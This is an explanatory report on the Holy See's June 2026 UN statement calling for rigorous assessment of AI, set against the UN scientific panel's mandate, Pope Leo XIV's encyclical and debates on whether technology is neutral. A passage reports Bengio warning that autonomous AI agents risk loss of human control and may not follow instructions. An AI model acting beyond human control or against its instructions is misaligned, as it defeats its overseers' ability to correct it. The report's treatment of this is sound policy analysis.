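# The Holy See's call for a rigorous assessment of AI and the UN scientific panel's first report

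## The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the Holy See's place at the UN

On 19 June 2026 the UN General Assembly held its first meeting with the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 40 experts who review AI research for governments. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, told the meeting that a "rigorous assessment" of AI's opportunities and risks was an act of responsibility, not an obstacle to progress. Its delegation, the Holy See Mission (2026), published the statement. Twelve days after the meeting, the panel released its preliminary report.

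### The Holy See as an observer state

The Holy See and Vatican City are legally distinct. The Holy See is the authority of the Pope as Bishop of Rome and head of the Catholic bishops, together with the government that exercises it. According to the Holy See Mission's *The Holy See Celebrates 54 Years as Permanent Observer*, it has its own legal personality under international law, so it can sign treaties and exchange ambassadors as the legal equal of a state. Vatican City State is the territory where this government sits. It became a state only through the Lateran Treaty, which the Holy See and Italy signed in 1929, whereas popes had been sending and receiving diplomatic missions since the fourth century. Vatican City also has a legal personality, but the Holy See represents it abroad and signs agreements on its behalf. The seat in the General Assembly therefore belongs to the Holy See,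 as the government of a worldwide church, rather than to Vatican City.

The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the UN since 6 April 1964. It chose this status over full membership because it wants to stay neutral in particular political disputes, which membership would make harder. Its rights in the General Assembly come from a July 2004 resolution, which the Holy See Mission reproduces in *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*. The Holy See may speak in the yearly general debate and on any agenda item of a plenary meeting, though only after the last member state on the list. It has a right of reply and can circulate papers as official UN documents without going through a member state. It may not vote or put forward candidates.

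The Holy See can co-sponsor only draft resolutions that refer to the Holy See, and never as the sole sponsor, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General*. But outside the Assembly's ordinary sessions, at UN conferences open to "all States", it votes like any other participant because it is a full member of at least one UN specialised agency, according to the same note.

So the Holy See could speak, but it could not submit names to the Assembly or vote on who would sit on the AI panel.

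### From the Global Digital Compact to 40 experts

The idea of a scientific panel came from the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that began work in 2023. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed both a panel of scientists and a global dialogue among governments. Member states took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future.

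The Compact committed governments to creating the two bodies but left the details for later. The UN General Assembly set out those details in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks.

Countries reached consensus despite a dispute over the panel's independence. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to keep a loose link to the panel so they could give it administrative guidance, and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Countries of the global North opposed any channel for government influence. Countries agreed much more widely that the panel needed protection from the large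 technology companies, which fund much of AI research. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, and Oweke says they adopted a vague resolution because it was politically expedient.

The Assembly's resolution asked the Secretary-General to publish an open call with criteria and then recommend 40 people for their expertise in AI and related fields, balanced by region and gender. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. Secretary-General António Guterres announced a list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The list had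 19 women and 21 men. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one.

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who received the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

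### The vote on the appointments

The Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but it did not appoint the members that way. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. (The UN has 193 member states, so 72 of them cast no vote at all.)

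The US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In the US view, the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer reported that the United States also would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members.

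The founding text offers little support for the worry about regulation, since neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make or enforce rules. The worry about influence is harder to answer, because a body with no binding powers can still shape what governments do, and its supporters hope that it will. On transparency, the UN published its criteria and Guterres named the bodies that reviewed the candidates, but neither disclosure shows how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 names to 40.

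Ukraine's representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and a possible conflict of interest. The UN's summary of the meeting contains no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

Most other speakers welcomed the appointments. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (the developing countries' bloc) and China, regretted the call for a vote, as did Mexico. The European Union and the United Kingdom said the panel's legitimacy depended on its independence. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI) as a core issue.

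### What the panel may and may not do

Five short clauses of Resolution 79/325 set out the panel's mandate. In the first and most important, the Assembly asks for "evidence-based scientific assessments" that synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It did not ask the panel to run experiments or test AI systems itself. The panel presents its results in one summary report a year, and adds thematic briefs on single subjects when it thinks them necessary.

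The UN General Assembly also specified that the yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which the panel words as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This means the panel can set out the evidence that bears on a decision, including where scientists disagree, but governments choose the policy.

The panel elects its co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, sets up working groups and may consult outside experts informally. It presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs also meet with the General Assembly to report on the panel's work and hear delegations' views. The first of these meetings took place on 19 June 2026.

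The Assembly limits the work of both the panel and the Dialogue to the "non-military domain" in the preamble to the resolution. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites this limit as the reason for leaving out autonomous weapons, as well as the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military.

The panel decides the content of its reports. Governments do not approve them, and the UN provides staff support but does not review or approve the findings. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the obvious model, governments help to frame the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. Oweke points out that an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, which is too slow for AI but leaves time for extensive review of the drafts. The AI panel has a yearly deadline, so it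 has to do without much of that review.

The panel relies mainly on disclosure to stay independent of private interests. Candidates had to declare any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. People who work in the industry can still serve, and Oweke counts four of the 40 members as having their main posts at large US technology companies. The resolution's only condition on the panel's donors is that their contributions be public, which lets outsiders question possible conflicts of interest but does not resolve them. The preliminary report lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private funder, the Omidyar Network Fund. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported in September that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after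 an investigation into the panel's links with donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

The panel's main subject is general-purpose AI, such as the systems behind chatbots, which can perform or adapt to a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to measure and compare models. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose AI.

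### How the panel feeds the Global Dialogue

Resolution 79/325 created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside the panel. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, where governments discuss international cooperation on AI with companies, researchers and civil society. Its subjects include the safety of AI systems, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the gap between countries with and without access to AI. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

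The panel presents its evidence at the Dialogue, where every government receives the same assessment at the same time, whatever its technical resources. Delegations then discuss what to do, and the Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary. The panel has said that it will take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and accept new tasks from member states.

The process becomes more political after the second Dialogue in 2027. The Dialogue's co-chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will go into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. The panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029, but governments can reconsider the panel's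 future well before then, when they will have very little of its work to judge.

### A preliminary report in 2026 and an annual report in 2027

The July 2026 document is a preliminary report, and the first annual report is due in 2027. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the UN's wording has varied. The UN promised an "inaugural annual report" for July 2026 in its FAQ, and the Holy See also referred to the panel's "first annual report" on 19 June.

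According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, Bengio had told delegates earlier in the same meeting that the time between the appointments in February and the Geneva meeting in July was too short for a comprehensive report. The panel had therefore chosen to deliver a preliminary assessment, and would produce its "first annual report in 2027". The press release of 1 July from the United Nations (2026) also gave 2027 as the date for the first comprehensive report. The panel wrote the July document in about three months and did not intend it to be complete, which matters when judging it.

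| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly adopts Resolution 79/325 |
| 25 September 2025 | The UN formally launches the Global Dialogue and opens the call for panel members |
| 4 February 2026 | Guterres announces the 40 proposed members |
| 12 February 2026 | The members' three-year terms begin |
| 3 March 2026 | The panel meets for the first time and elects Bengio and Ressa |
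| 19 June 2026 | The co-chairs brief the General Assembly, and the Holy See responds |
| 1 July 2026 | The panel releases its preliminary report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva |
| May 2027 | The second Global Dialogue meets in New York, with the first annual report due to inform it |

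## What the Holy See told the General Assembly on 19 June 2026

The Holy See's statement is under 400 words. Its delegate spoke last and took just under three minutes, the limit for a single delegation. The automatic, unofficial transcript from UN Transcripts shows 34 speakers from the floor before him. The meeting had no fixed list of speakers, and delegations pressed a button to ask for the floor, but the Holy See's place at the end fits the usual rule that observers follow member states.

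Apart from small slips, the delegate kept to the text that the Holy See Mission published. That text begins with "Madam President", meaning Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, who had opened the meeting. The delegate said "Mr. Chair" instead, presumably because someone else was presiding by then.

### The speaker

Neither the published text nor the transcript names the delegate. The Holy See Mission (2026) identifies him in its June newsletter as Monsignor Marco Formica, a counselor (a diplomatic rank below head of mission). Catholic World News also names him in Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘rigorous assessment’ of AI*.

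A counselor gave the statement while the Mission had no permanent head. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia had held the post until 7 March, when Pope Leo XIV made him nuncio (papal ambassador) to the United States, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 07.03.2026* (2026). The Pope did not name a successor, Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, until 25 July, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments, 25.07.2026* (2026). In between, other diplomats ran the Mission as chargé d'affaires, or acting head. Monsignor Robert D. Murphy spoke in that role on 11 June, and Formica did so on 25 and 30 June. Formica had also delivered a statement about peace as chargé d'affaires a year earlier, according to Christian's *Holy See tells UN* (2025).

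*The Vatican's Call for a More Human-Centred AI* (2026), which a Catholic site posted on 21 June, attributes an address on AI at the United Nations to a different speaker, Caccia, whom it calls Permanent Observer. This is almost certainly not a report of the 19 June meeting, because Caccia had left that post three months earlier. On 10 June he spoke to the US bishops in Orlando as nuncio (Caccia, 2026, *Address of Papal Nuncio Most Rev. Gabriele Caccia*).

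The item's content also differs from what Formica said. According to the item, Caccia spoke about fraternity and critical thinking. It also covers privacy and the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles from 2020. Formica mentioned none of these. The item gives no date for the address, so it probably describes an older one. That may be the speech of 7 May 2025, *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia* (Caccia, 2025), in which he cited the Rome Call and warned that people set fraternity aside for efficiency. But he did not mention critical thinking or privacy there.

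### The argument, step by step

Formica drew on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo's May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) about protecting the human person in the age of AI. After thanking the co-chairs, he made six claims, in this order.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Source in the footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies are not yet fully predictable, so their effects on human dignity and the common good are hard to assess | Empirical | *Magnifica Humanitas*, paragraph 4 |
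| The governance of AI needs a sound scientific foundation, so the panel's mission is welcome | A judgement about how to govern | Resolution 79/325, paragraph 1(a) |
| A rigorous assessment of opportunities and risks is an act of responsibility, not an obstacle to progress | Moral, with an empirical claim inside it | None |
| The assessment is especially important because norms, institutions and safeguards develop more slowly than the technology, and the gap is widening | Empirical | None |
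| Technology is never neutral, because it reflects the priorities of those who design, finance, regulate and use it | Partly empirical, partly philosophical | None |
| Ethics must inform the technical work from the outset | Moral | *Magnifica Humanitas*, paragraph 104 |

The opening claim about predictability can support different policies. If nobody can foresee what a technology will do, one person may want to wait for clearer evidence before making rules, and another may want to hold the technology back until its makers can show that it is safe. Formica took neither course and turned to the scientists instead. That is reasonable, but he did not mention that when effects are less predictable, governments need an assessment more but can learn less from it. Bengio had acknowledged this limit earlier in the meeting, when he warned delegates that some of the evidence they wanted did not exist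 yet.

Formica welcomed the panel and loosely paraphrased its mandate as a mission to "evaluate carefully the risks and impacts of AI". The mandate is to synthesise research, which is a more modest job than evaluating AI directly, and it covers opportunities as well as risks and impacts. Formica included opportunities in his next claim.

That claim about responsibility is the statement's central moral point. Formica did not say who believes that assessment is an obstacle to progress. The nearest objection on record is the US warning in February that the UN should not "regulate or stifle" technologies. He also did not say whose responsibility he meant. It could be the panel's responsibility to do the work honestly, or governments' responsibility to request the assessment and read it.

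The contrast Formica drew is also not a strict one, since an assessment can be responsible and still slow something down. A regulator does both when it tests a product before release and finds it unsafe. His claim is probably true of this panel, which reviews published research and has no power to delay a product. Whether its findings slow anyone down depends on what governments do with them. Someone could accept his claim about the panel and still object to compulsory testing of AI models.

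Formica gave no figures or examples for the "widening gap" between technology and rules, though few people in the room would have asked for any. Baerbock had said in her opening remarks that technology often moves faster than people's ability to govern it, and Bengio had made a similar point. Formica didn't explain why slow rules should make an assessment more important. The gap might equally be a reason to write rules faster, with whatever evidence is available. His argument assumes that better evidence will help governments make rules sooner, or at least make better ones. This is plausible, and it is much of the reason the Assembly created the panel, but a government can also use the wait for evidence as an excuse for doing nothing.

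In his last two claims, Formica moved from the effects of AI to its design. He said every system embodies choices "through what it measures, ignores, and optimises". He then quoted Pope Leo's view that it isn't enough to ask whether people use a system for good or bad purposes, and that one must also examine how its makers designed it and what idea of the human person and society is built into its data and models.

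One could accept the case for assessing AI and reject the demand that ethics come first, or the reverse, but together they widen what an assessment would have to cover. If the important choices are made before anyone uses a system, a study of its uses will miss them. That demand also applies mainly to people the panel does not direct, such as the developers who pick the training data and decide what a model should optimise.

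Formica closed with the Holy See's aims for AI, which are to promote human dignity, uphold the common good and preserve "the God-given vocation of the human person". That last phrase is the only openly theological one in the statement. None of the six claims depends on it, so a delegate with no religious belief could accept the argument and disagree only about the aims.

### What the statement leaves out

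The Holy See proposed no rule, pause, treaty or new institution. It named no company, country, AI system or particular harm, and did not mention jobs, children or disinformation. It asked the co-chairs no questions, though delegations had the chance to ask them at the meeting.

The Holy See had been more specific in May 2025, when Caccia warned a UN forum on science and technology that AI in health care could reinforce a "medicine for the rich" model. He also asked for "common ethical guardrails" in the international bodies then under discussion, including the scientific panel. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI* indicates that the Holy See was more demanding again at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, a few weeks after Formica spoke. The June text may therefore be general partly because of the occasion. Formica had three minutes, and the Assembly had called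 the meeting to hear from a panel that does not recommend policies, so a list of proposed rules would have been out of place.

The other large omission was a definition of "rigorous". The occasion doesn't explain it, because a meeting with the panel was a good place to give one. Formica could have asked the panel to publish its methods, state its confidence in each finding, or show how it keeps industry money from influencing its conclusions. Some standards of rigour also take time to meet. If the panel waits for strong studies, its findings will be sounder but later, and by then companies may have replaced the systems studied. Formica wanted rigour and was worried about speed, but he didn't say which should take priority when the two conflict. These omissions make his request easy for almost any government to support, but leave plenty of room for argument about whether the panel has met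 it.

Formica also followed his prepared text and called the July document the "first annual report", although both co-chairs had already described it as preliminary. Ethiopia's delegate had done the same. The phrase suggests that the Holy See expected a fuller assessment than the panel had planned for July.

### The co-chairs' replies

Bengio answered first. He began with the autonomy of AI systems and how it relates to their dual use, meaning that the same abilities can serve both good and harmful ends. He said several delegations had raised this subject, and listed Russia, Indonesia, the Holy See, Algeria and France.

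Formica had not mentioned autonomy, AI agents or human control. Algeria's delegate had spoken of systems becoming too autonomous, and Russia's had asked about human oversight, so those two clearly belong on the list. Bengio may have been thinking of dual use when he listed the others, since the passage Formica quoted from the encyclical refers to "good or bad purposes" and France's delegate had said that AI can bring good and evil. Or he may have misremembered after so many speeches. Either way, his remark is poor evidence that the Holy See raised the autonomy of AI on 19 June.

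Bengio's answer does bear on Formica's opening point about predictability. He said companies want AI agents to take over work that people now do on computers, and an agent is not efficient if a human has to check it every five minutes. The productivity gain therefore comes with a risk of losing control. He added that leading companies plan to build AI systems that design their own successors, and that scientists do not yet know how to make sure AI systems follow their instructions. He thought this mattered less for a chatbot, where a person is always involved, than for an agent working by itself.

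Neither co-chair took up the demand that ethics shape design from the outset. Before Formica spoke, Bengio had told delegates that the panel's job was to bring evidence, while countries would bring their values and preferences to the Global Dialogue. Under that division of labour, the panel could report which choices developers build into a model and what effects those choices have, but would leave others to judge whether the choices were good. The Holy See may have wanted the assessment itself to include ethical judgement, which would go beyond the role Bengio described, but Formica's wording doesn't make this clear.

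Ressa replied to the Holy See by name. She thanked it for Pope Leo's encyclical, then only weeks old, and looked forward to "more". She said the panel had read and discussed the encyclical, although its mandate is to review research and not religious teaching. She did not say what the members thought of it or whether it had changed anything in their report.

### How the press reported it

The coverage was brief, and each outlet emphasised a different part of the statement. Catholic World News, the news service of Catholic Culture, put "rigorous assessment" in its headline on 22 June and quoted the two sentences about responsibility and the widening gap. It left out the second half, on neutrality and ethics in design. The Holy See Mission's own newsletter emphasised that half, devoting two of the three sentences in its summary to it.

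El Catolicismo's *IA*, a Spanish-language article from the Archdiocese of Bogotá's newspaper, gave a fuller account, taken from the Holy See's own news service, Vatican News. It quoted the passage on neutrality at length. Its headline mentioned only the evaluation of AI's risks, but its first sentence also mentioned the opportunities. Formica had said that norms develop more slowly than technology. The article made this claim stronger, saying that technology moves "incomparably" faster than national and international rules are made. Like Catholic World News, it repeated the phrase "first annual report" and did not mention the co-chairs' replies.

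The least accurate version came from the Russian state broadcaster RT, which also relied on Vatican News. The headline of RT en Español's *Vaticano aprueba evaluación de la IA tras contemplar sus riesgos éticos* (2026) translates as "Vatican approves evaluation of AI after considering its ethical risks". The Spanish verb can simply mean "approves of", and the article later describes the Holy See's support for the panel. But its first sentence says the delegation approved a direct evaluation of the principles that govern AI, which sounds like a formal decision. The Holy See had no such decision to make because it is an observer without a vote.

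## The encyclical behind the statement, and whether technology can be neutral

Formica quoted Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* twice on 19 June, on how hard new technologies are to predict and on the need to examine their design. His other main philosophical claim, that technology is never neutral, has been Vatican teaching for at least a decade. Formica did not define "assessment", but the encyclical and earlier Vatican texts give some idea of what the Holy See means by it.

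### The authority of an encyclical

Popes address encyclicals to bishops, Catholics in general and often the wider public, as katoliku.ee's *Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical “Magnifica humanitas”* (2026) explains. They have used these letters to set out the Church's positions on subjects such as war, poverty and family life.

An encyclical has high authority for Catholics, but not the highest. Pius XII wrote in *Humani Generis* (1950) that the teaching in encyclicals demands assent, even though popes do not use their supreme teaching power in them. The Second Vatican Council asked in 1964 for a "religious submission of mind and will" to a pope's ordinary teaching. Theologians usually apply this more strictly to moral principles than to a pope's reading of the facts. A Catholic's view that AI is more predictable than Leo believes is therefore easier to defend than a denial that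 people have equal dignity. An encyclical has no legal force for the governments in the General Assembly, so Formica could only offer its arguments on their merits.

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. The signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In that 1891 letter, Pope Leo XIII responded to the industrial revolution by defending workers' rights to earn a just wage and form associations. In 2025, Leo XIV gave the letter as a reason for choosing his name and compared AI to the industrial revolution.

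The new letter has five chapters and about 42,000 words, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026). That is more than a hundred times the length of Formica's statement. Beyond AI, Leo warns about a spreading culture of power and the return of war as a tool of international politics. He also asks that technology develop "without the heart regressing".

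### What Leo wrote about assessment

The point about predictability is in paragraph 4, where Leo is concerned about long-term effects on "the dignity of individuals and the common good". Both terms have settled meanings in Catholic teaching. The Holy See's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence, describes dignity as a worth that doesn't depend on a person's skills, achievements or success. It defines the common good as the social conditions that let people, alone or in groups, reach their fulfilment more fully and easily.

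These definitions set the standard for an assessment. A scientific panel can report how often a hiring program rejects older applicants, but measurement can't settle whether the program treats them as people or as scores. Someone who accepts the Vatican's standard needs the panel's kind of evidence but would not consider it a complete assessment.

Formica's quotation about design comes from paragraph 104, where Leo cites a passage of *Antiqua et Nova* that is more measured than the slogan about neutrality. Over three paragraphs, *Antiqua et Nova* argues that AI can serve good or bad ends, so any moral judgement has to consider its use. But the means and the picture of human beings built into the product also matter, so people should evaluate them together with the ends.

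The best-known line in Formica's speech, which describes assessment as an act of responsibility, also comes from the encyclical. It closely follows paragraph 106, although he gave no reference for it. Leo's version includes a clause about a slower pace that is missing from the text the Holy See Mission published. Without that clause, the sentence is only a request for governments to study AI, which few would refuse. The clause would have raised the question of whether anyone should slow down, and the United States had already objected to the panel on roughly those grounds.

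### Earlier Vatican work on AI

The Vatican's first widely noticed statement on AI was the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Its first signatories, on 28 February 2020, were Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia of the Pontifical Academy for Life, senior executives of Microsoft and IBM, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and an Italian minister, according to the Rome Call's *The First Signatories*. They promised to promote "algor-ethics", meaning the ethical use of AI under a set of principles. The principles, listed in the Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*, are transparency (people must be able to explain what a system does), inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, security and privacy.

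Fortune (2020) reported that Google, Facebook and Amazon had not signed. It also predicted that critics would call the document vague, impractical and weak on enforcement, as they had other ethical charters for AI. The criticism about enforcement is hard to dispute, because a signatory that ignored the principles would have faced little more than embarrassment.

The Church has also talked to the industry in private through the Minerva Dialogues, a yearly meeting in Rome where scientists, engineers, executives, lawyers and philosophers discuss digital technology with Church officials and theologians. Pope Francis (2023), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, told them to make human dignity "the key criterion in evaluating emerging technologies". He said that data alone cannot measure a person's value, and warned against leaving social and economic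 decisions to algorithms because their data may reflect society's prejudices. He also asked whether national and international institutions could hold technology companies accountable. Leo quotes this address in paragraph 102 of the encyclical.

Nine months later Francis devoted his message for the World Day of Peace, on 1 January 2024, to AI. This is the most concrete of the texts. Pope Francis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, made several requests that go well beyond the June statement:

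- a binding international treaty to regulate how people develop and use AI
- new or stronger bodies to examine ethical questions and protect the people affected
- human oversight of weapon systems that is "adequate, meaningful and consistent"
- "ethics by design", with ethical questions raised at the start of research and again at every later stage, through to marketing.

Francis also wanted people to judge new technologies by human dignity and fraternity before using them. That is a much stronger form of assessment than a yearly review of published research. Much of that research covers AI systems that companies have already released, so it comes too late to inform those releases, though it can guide later decisions.

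*Antiqua et Nova* followed in January 2025. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education wrote it, and Francis approved it two weeks before its release, according to USCCB's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*. As a departmental note, it ranks below an encyclical, but it covers responsibility in more detail. In it, the Holy See argues that only people can be moral agents, so someone must remain answerable at every stage of a decision that uses AI. This is difficult with deep neural networks, because even experts struggle to see how they reach their results, and some of the consequences may take years to appear. Unlike Formica, *Antiqua et Nova* also warns that people may lose some control over AI systems as these learn more independently.

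By 2026 so many Vatican offices were working on AI that Leo approved a commission to coordinate them. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Dicastery (department) for Promoting Integral Human Development, announced it in May. It brings together representatives of four dicasteries and three pontifical academies, and Czerny's department coordinates it for the first year (Czerny, *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi*, 2026). At their first meeting on 17 June, two days before Formica spoke in New York, the members discussed mapping the work already under way and writing guidelines for the use of AI inside the Holy See (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time*, 2026). The commission mostly helps offices share information. It doesn't test AI systems or review evidence, so the Holy See still depends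 on bodies like the UN panel for that.

### How people received the encyclical

Leo presented the encyclical himself, which most popes have left to cardinals. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was in the audience, according to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas*. At the commission's first meeting, Czerny spoke of the encyclical's "strong resonance". Villanova, the Catholic university where Leo earned his first degree, called the encyclical a guidepost on moral questions.

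None of this is strong evidence of the letter's influence. Czerny serves in the government that issued it, Villanova is fond of the pope as its most famous graduate, and Olah's presence doesn't show that he or his company agreed with the letter. Ressa's thanks at the UN are slightly stronger evidence, because she was speaking for a secular scientific panel whose members had read it.

The criticism that Fortune anticipated for the Rome Call also applies to at least part of the encyclical. The sentence from paragraph 104 calls for finding the vision of humanity in a system's data and models, but gives no method for doing so. Two careful examiners could disagree about what vision a chatbot contains, or whether it contains one. A papal letter can reasonably supply principles and leave methods to specialists, but the specialists need a clearer version of the claim. Philosophers of technology have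 argued about what it could mean since long before chatbots existed.

### Three things "never neutral" can mean

The mildest version of the claim that technology is not neutral is that designs reflect their makers' choices. People chose the length of a hammer's handle and the texts in a language model's training data. In this sense no technology is neutral, because nobody can make anything without choosing. But this version only describes how a product came about, and many of those choices make no moral difference.

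A stronger version is that designs favour some uses over others. A bench with armrests every half metre is easy to sit on but hard to sleep on, regardless of what the city council intended. This claim is about effects, which vary in degree, so an outsider can often test it.

The strongest version of the claim that technology is not neutral is that artefacts are good or bad in themselves, whatever anyone intends or does with them. A thumbscrew, for example, would be evil even in a museum case.

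Vatican documents support the first two versions. Francis made a claim about effects in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'*, where he wrote that technological products are not neutral because they create a framework that shapes how people live, often to suit powerful groups. In his 2024 peace message, he put more weight on origins, writing that the direction of research reflects "personal, social and cultural values". Formica's sentence about the priorities of those who "design, finance, regulate, and use" technology is also about origins, and resembles a line in *Antiqua et Nova* about the worldview of developers, owners, users and regulators.

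The third version fits badly with the rest of the teaching. If only people are moral agents and AI can serve good or bad ends, an AI system is not itself morally good or bad. One can read the phrase about a vision "embedded" in data and models as shorthand for what the makers assumed and how that affects what the product does, although it sounds like a claim about the system itself.

### Winner's bridges and Pitt's reply

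The classic argument against neutrality is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), by the American political theorist Langdon Winner. It opens with the low overpasses that Robert Moses, the official who built much of New York's public infrastructure, ordered for the parkways of Long Island. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner reported that they were meant to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport. The overpasses kept bus passengers from reaching Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, and continued to do so after he was gone.

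This example is memorable but questionable. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that buses and other commercial vehicles were already banned from the parkways, and that other roads led to the beach. If so, the low bridges added little to the existing ban.

Winner's better example was the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Plant breeders developed harder, less tasty tomatoes that could withstand the machine. Winner argued that the machine, in that economy, favoured large growers even when everyone used it as its designers intended. He did not think that anyone had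 plotted against small farmers.

He then argued, more boldly, that some technologies require a particular kind of politics, or at least fit much better with one kind. He said the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command in any state that owns one, because it is so dangerous. He considered solar power as an example of a better fit, since its supporters thought it suited a decentralised society better than nuclear power did.

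Joseph Pitt, an American philosopher of technology, defended its neutrality in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014). He described a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates their actions. By this definition, a bridge can't have values because it can't endorse anything. Pitt also asked where the values in Moses's overpasses were supposed to be. Someone who inspects the overpasses or their plans finds dimensions and materials, and learns about prejudice only by studying Moses. Furthermore, many people with different aims contribute to any large project. If all their values end up in the product, saying that it contains values tells us almost nothing about it.

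Pitt's argument works well against the idea that objects have moral value in themselves, but much less well against the idea that designs favour some uses. If an engineer had built an identical overpass merely to save on concrete, buses still wouldn't fit under it. Pitt could accept this and say that the low clearance is a physical fact, which people then judge by their own values. Winner could agree and add that people should make that judgement before the overpass is built.

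The remaining disagreement between them is partly about words, but each view also raises a practical worry. Talking about biased machines may let the people who built them escape blame, while those who insist that tools are neutral may look only at the last user and ignore decisions made years earlier that left that person with few options. The Holy See tries to avoid both mistakes by combining Pitt's view of who is responsible with something close to Winner's view of what needs examining.

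### The European Union's sentence

Earlier in the same UN meeting, Daphné Barbotte said on behalf of the European Union that technology is "not inherently good or bad" and that the outcome depends on "the way it is used". Whether this contradicts Formica's claim that technology is "never neutral" depends on which version of that claim he meant.

| What "never neutral" means | What evidence could support it | Conflict with the EU's sentence |
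|---|---|---|
| Designs carry their makers' choices | Records of the design, the data and the objectives | None |
| Designs favour some uses over others | Tests of what a product does in ordinary use | Only if the EU meant that use alone matters |
| Artefacts have moral value in themselves | None that a scientist could collect, since the question is philosophical | Direct |

The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) largely settles the middle row. Barbotte's next sentence begins "This is why" and says that people must design, develop and deploy AI systems in ways that respect dignity, equality and human rights. This reasoning is slightly odd, because if only use mattered, there would be no need to regulate design. Her conclusion makes sense if design influences how people will use a system and what happens when they do, which Formica also believed.

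The two delegations disagreed about a slogan but agreed on most of the substance. Neither suggested, as a real opponent of the Holy See would have to, that developers owe the public nothing more than a working tool and that all moral questions begin with the customer.

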